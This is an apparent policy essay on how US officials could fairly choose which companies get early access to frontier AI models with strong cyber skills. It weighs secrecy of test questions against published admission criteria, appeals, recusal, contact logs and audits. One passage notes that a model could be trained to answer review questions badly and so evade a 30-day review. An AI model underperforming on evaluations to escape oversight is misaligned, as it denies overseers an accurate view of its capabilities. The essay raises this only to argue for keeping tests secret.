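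The vendor could remove only the last obstacle by itself, perhaps within weeks, if the requirements were public. This is a good reason to check everyone whenever a model is safe enough. When it is not, the hospital centre could nominate the vendor and the developer could make the final choice, because it knows what the model can do and how many new users it can supervise. Officials could still add names to cover systems that only they know are critical. If they could not remove names, the founder's opinions would matter much less.

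## What would a fair procedure contain, and what must stay secret?

Under a fair procedure, officials would publish the conditions for joining an early-access list, decide before a new model is ready which companies meet them, and give every rejected company a reason and a quick second opinion. They would have good reason to keep their test questions and their intelligence about threats secret, but much less reason to hide the conditions of entry.

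### The case for secrecy

If the NSA published the questions it uses to measure a model's cyber skill, a developer could train its model to answer them badly and avoid a 30-day review, even though the model was still good at attacking computers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that foreign governments and criminals could also use the questions to test and improve their own systems.

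A published list of members would help thieves. Anyone who wanted to steal access to an unreleased model would know which companies to target, and could start by sending fake login pages to staff at the ones that looked least well defended.

Officials may also know things they cannot make public. Suppose they admit a company that makes pump controllers because an intelligence agency has overheard foreign hackers planning to attack it. If they published that reason, the hackers would learn that the agency was listening to them.

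The White House has barely made this case in public. In August an official told reporters only that the government did not have to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, according to The Next Web. The government went further in October, when it refused Protect Democracy's request for records in a letter that warned of "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It gave this reason even for withholding the 28 messages that name trusted partners, and said it could not separate out any part that was safe to release.

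### What critics want published

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a coalition of 28 organisations that wrote to President Trump on 9 September. Most of them lean left, but Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which lean right, also signed. The coalition accepted that the government might have "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" of the framework, but wanted it to publish the "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They warned that showing the framework only to the largest AI companies could lead to regulatory capture.

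The coalition did not explain how to separate the secret parts from the rest. The Next Web complained that the coalition had not answered the best argument for secrecy, which is that a published framework shows adversaries what the government checks and what it doesn't. Its article suggests that officials can reveal who reviews a model and how long they take without revealing the tests. The coalition's letter is mainly about how the government reviews models and does not mention trusted partners.

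In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy memo by Mingyan Liu, dealt with them directly. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after inviting public comment and consulting the NSA and CISA. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an applicant should have to show:

- a specific job in protecting critical infrastructure that early access would help it do
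- enough security to protect the model
- a benefit to the public that matches its own commercial advantage
- a willingness to log its use of the model and take responsibility for it

A company could be a customer of the developer, but officials could not select it for that reason. They would also re-evaluate members periodically.

Most of these criteria are sensible, but officials would struggle to measure a company's commercial advantage. Admitting direct competitors on the same day would be simpler.

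The memo also describes the last time the government set up a security partnership without clear criteria. CISA created the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to plan defences with private companies, and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security vendors. CISA's advisory committee later told it to explain how companies could join. Five of the nine early members that the memo names (Amazon, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks) became launch partners of Project Glasswing in 2026. They may be the most important companies for the job, but without criteria an outsider cannot tell whether they were chosen for that reason or because they were already familiar.

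### What could officials safely publish?

| Item | Value to an attacker | Value to an applicant | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Shows which skills to train, and how to avoid review | None | Keep secret |
| Capability threshold | Shows roughly when officials will restrict a model | Shows which models may have an early-access list | Publish a rough version |
| Admission criteria | Very little | Shows whether to apply and what to improve first | Publish |
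| Members' names | Shows where to try to steal access | Shows whether its rivals have the model | Publish at general release, with a few exceptions |
| Reasons for refusal | May expose a company's weaknesses or an intelligence source | Shows what to correct or challenge | Give to the applicant alone |
| Totals by sector | Hints at which sectors have little protection | Shows whether officials are neglecting its sector | Publish, but hide very small numbers |

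The order itself requires little of this secrecy. Its text in the Federal Register classifies the process for testing models but does not require officials to keep the criteria for trusted partners secret, so they could publish some of those criteria without changing the order.

Applicants don't need the test questions, but keeping them secret makes it harder for outsiders to catch the NSA's mistakes. The NSA helps write the benchmark and also decides which models meet it. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests in secure facilities. The NSA's director would still make the decision. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but their sponsor, the Pentagon,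 is fighting Anthropic in court, so Anthropic might not consider them neutral.

The threshold matters more to developers than to applicants. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will count as covered. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, suggests borrowing a solution from export controls. For encryption and computer hardware, the government has long published simple limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could publish a limit on the computation used in training. De Mooy concedes that developers could stay just below such a limit or improve a model cheaply after training. Officials would therefore still need the secret tests.

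Admission criteria are much safer to publish. If a published rule required members to protect at least 200 banks, an attacker would learn little from it that vendors don't already advertise. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares the framework to bank regulation, where outside auditors know what counts as a violation (Rocco, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). Bank regulation also shows that criteria can be public while results stay secret, since American regulators publish the factors they use to rate a bank's health but keep each bank's rating confidential.

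Whether to publish the names of companies with early access is harder to decide. A thief could use the names to choose targets, but some companies evidently accept that risk, since Anthropic named its 11 launch partners in April and Zscaler announced its membership to investors. The public needs the names mainly to check for favouritism, and that check can wait until general release, when there is no early access left to steal. Officials could still leave out a company whose membership would reveal something sensitive. Developers may consider their customer lists confidential, but they and their members could agree to later publication as a condition of taking part.

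A rejected company needs to know why it failed, but its competitors don't, so officials can tell it privately that, for example, its login system is weak. If the reason comes from intelligence, they can give the company a summary that hides the source, as they do for some travellers on the no-fly list.

Publishing totals by sector would show whether officials had neglected a sector, without naming any applicant. If officials admitted 40 of the 60 banks that applied and two of the 90 hospitals, Congress could ask why. An attacker might conclude that hospitals were poorly protected, but attackers already know that. De Mooy wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. Officials could easily add the number of trusted partners, since they already have the names in those 28 messages. But days after Trump signed the order, the administration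 reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy.

### Safeguards before a model is ready

The most useful criteria would cover what an applicant could repair and who depends on it. For example, a vendor might qualify if at least 200 banks, hospitals or utilities used its software and it had fixed serious flaws promptly for the past year. Such criteria would prevent officials from inventing a condition after seeing who had applied, and make it harder to admit a friend who did not qualify. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that writing such criteria would cost $2.5 million, and that monitoring and revising them would cost less than $1 million a year.

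That estimate leaves out the work of judging applications. If 1,000 companies applied each year and each application took ten hours to review, officials would need about six full-time staff. Public comment would also delay the criteria by a month or more, and the largest vendors would probably write the longest comments.

If officials kept a standing list, they would not know which model was coming next when they approved a company, so it would be harder to tailor the list to a friend's commercial plans. When a developer had a model ready, it could invite approved companies according to the kinds of flaw the model was good at finding. The main drawback is that information goes out of date. A company might dismiss its security team a month after winning approval, so approved companies would have to report such changes. A company added in an emergency could go through the normal check in the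 next round.

If officials rank applicants by how many people they protect, large companies will fill the list. Reserving places for small operators would prevent this but would exclude some larger applicants. Suppose officials reserve 30 of 200 places, and each small operator protects 200,000 people, while the company it replaces would have protected 2 million. The list could then protect up to 54 million fewer people. The loss would probably be smaller, because many of those people also use software that other members repair. A community bank with no programmers could do little with the model, so most reserved places should go to the small vendors that maintain such banks' software. Officials would have to check who owned and financed these vendors, as the FCC did in the DISH Network case.

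### Safeguards when officials decide

A one-page refusal letter could name the condition the applicant failed and give the evidence. An official who disliked a company's politics could still invent a pretext, but would then have to apply the same standard to companies whose politics the official liked, or risk exposure. If 800 of 1,000 applicants failed and each letter took two hours, writing them would take 1,600 hours, or about one official's working year.

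Companies denied early access also need someone who can correct mistaken rejections. De Mooy proposes letting a developer appeal to another government authority if it disagrees with a decision about its model. Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August what appeal process developers would have, according to Campus Technology. But De Mooy and the senators did not propose an appeal for companies left off the list, and neither did the Federation of American Scientists.

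Such a company could ask a reviewer with a security clearance to read its whole file, including any secret evidence, and decide within two weeks. The reviewer should not work for the office that made the decision. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which receives developers' customer lists, is part of the Executive Office of the President. That body has no inspector general, so the reviewer would have to come from elsewhere, such as the Department of Homeland Security. Even then, an official who serves the same president might hesitate to overrule the White House. A reviewer at the GAO, which answers to Congress, would be more independent but could probably only recommend admission.

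Some companies would ask for a review without real grounds, which would waste the reviewer's time. But the reviews should not delay anyone else's access.

Recusal means an official with a personal interest in a decision takes no part in it. Federal law already bars most executive-branch employees, though not the president, from matters that affect their own finances. A stricter rule could also exclude officials from applications by any company that had employed them in the past two years, or by its direct competitors. But people who understand security software have often worked for the companies that make it, so a very strict rule would leave the decisions to people who know less.

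A contact log would record the date, participants and subject of every conversation about a pending application. It would expose a member that privately urged officials to reject its rival. The FCC already requires people who lobby it in many proceedings to file a summary, generally within two business days. Keeping a log takes only minutes per conversation, but it might make some companies less willing to warn officials about a competitor's poor security. Officials could keep such warnings confidential until an auditor had read them. The log would still miss conversations that neither side reported, such as one between a company's owner and the president over dinner.

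### Safeguards during and after the head start

Limits on product development, sales pitches and securities trading until general release would make a place on the list less commercially valuable, so companies would have less reason to lobby for one. But the public would wait a little longer for some useful security products. The limits would also be difficult to enforce, because a security vendor that repairs its scanner also improves a product it sells. The access logs described in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) could help identify obvious misuse, but not cases where an engineer remembered a good idea and used it later.

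Members' special access should end automatically at general release. If a developer keeps a version with fewer safeguards for vetted users, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos 5.2, former list members should have to meet the same conditions as everyone else who wants it.

Officials could defeat this rule by persuading a developer to postpone general release, because the order does not limit the length of the head start. De Mooy proposes a maximum length for the government's review, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and stated their reasons. A similar limit could apply to the head start. With such a limit, officials might discover a serious problem on the last day and have only hours to act. But they acted quickly in June, when they imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

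A later audit would test whether officials had followed their own rules. After a model's general release, the GAO could check a random sample of decisions against the applications, refusals and contact logs, including the secret parts. If 5 per cent of decisions broke the rules, a sample of 60 would include at least one violation about 95 per cent of the time. If only 1 per cent did, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent. The auditor would also have to recognise the violation. An audit would come too late to win back a rejected vendor's customers, but expecting one would give officials a reason to be careful.

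### One application, from start to finish

Suppose a company with 35 employees makes software that 260 community banks use to approve payments. To qualify for early access, a vendor must serve at least 200 banks. Officials count only 140 because the other 120 buy the software from a reseller under a different name. They reject the vendor and explain why. The vendor sends the reviewer the reseller's customer list. The reviewer phones ten of those banks, confirms that they use the software, and admits the vendor.

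The table gives invented dates in 2027 for this case. In both columns, officials take 31 days to decide, the vendor takes a week to ask for a review, and the reviewer takes two weeks. The developer releases the model to the government on 3 May, to list members on 2 June and to the public on 16 June.

| Step | With a standing list | If applications open when the government gets the model |
|---|---|---|
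| Vendor applies | 12 February | 3 May |
| Officials reject it | 15 March | 3 June |
| Vendor asks for a review | 22 March | 10 June |
| Reviewer admits it | 5 April | 24 June |
| Early access | Full 14 days | None |

With a standing list, the vendor wins its case four weeks before even the government has the model, rather than eight days after general release. Without the list, the decision would probably come even later in practice, because the vendor might not hear of the model until members received it on 2 June, in which case the review would end in late July.

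A vendor that applied on 2 June would still get four days of early access if officials hurried and decided in five days, the vendor replied in two and the reviewer took three. But officials would have little time to discover the reseller, and the vendor would have hardly any time to fix what it found.

The government's 30 days with the model would also leave time to resolve late disputes. If officials removed the vendor on 10 May because of a reported leak, the vendor could take up to a week to ask for a review and still have an answer by 31 May, two days before members received the model.

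### Would procedure slow defence down?

The officials in charge may not welcome any of this. Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*, reports that Sean Cairncross, who heads the office that receives the customer lists, warned in October against too much regulation of AI and called for closer collaboration with industry. An official who shared that view could argue that filling out forms takes time away from repairing software. Another objection is that the procedure could favor large companies, which employ people to complete applications and argue appeals. In a company of 35, the same engineer may have to write both the application and the patches.

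The objection about speed is the easier one to answer, because officials would do most of the work months before a model was ready, and no member would have to wait while a rejected company asked for a review. Defenders would lose time only if officials refused to make exceptions in an emergency.

The objection about lawyers is partly right, but unwritten rules favour large companies even more. A small vendor can read a page of published conditions, but it can't afford to hire somebody to find out what officials want. In June, the law firm Morrison Foerster told developers in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that engaging early with the government might let them "shape trusted partner networks". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the framework and sent joint comments, according to a Politico report cited by Campus Technology. The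 White House reportedly accepted their request that it not interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares two versions of a product.

Written rules can become longer and more expensive to follow over time, especially if existing members help to write them. To prevent this, officials could keep the application short enough for an engineer to complete in an afternoon, and check facts themselves, as the reviewer did by phoning the banks. If the audit found that a condition kept out small companies without reducing the risk of leaks, officials could drop it.
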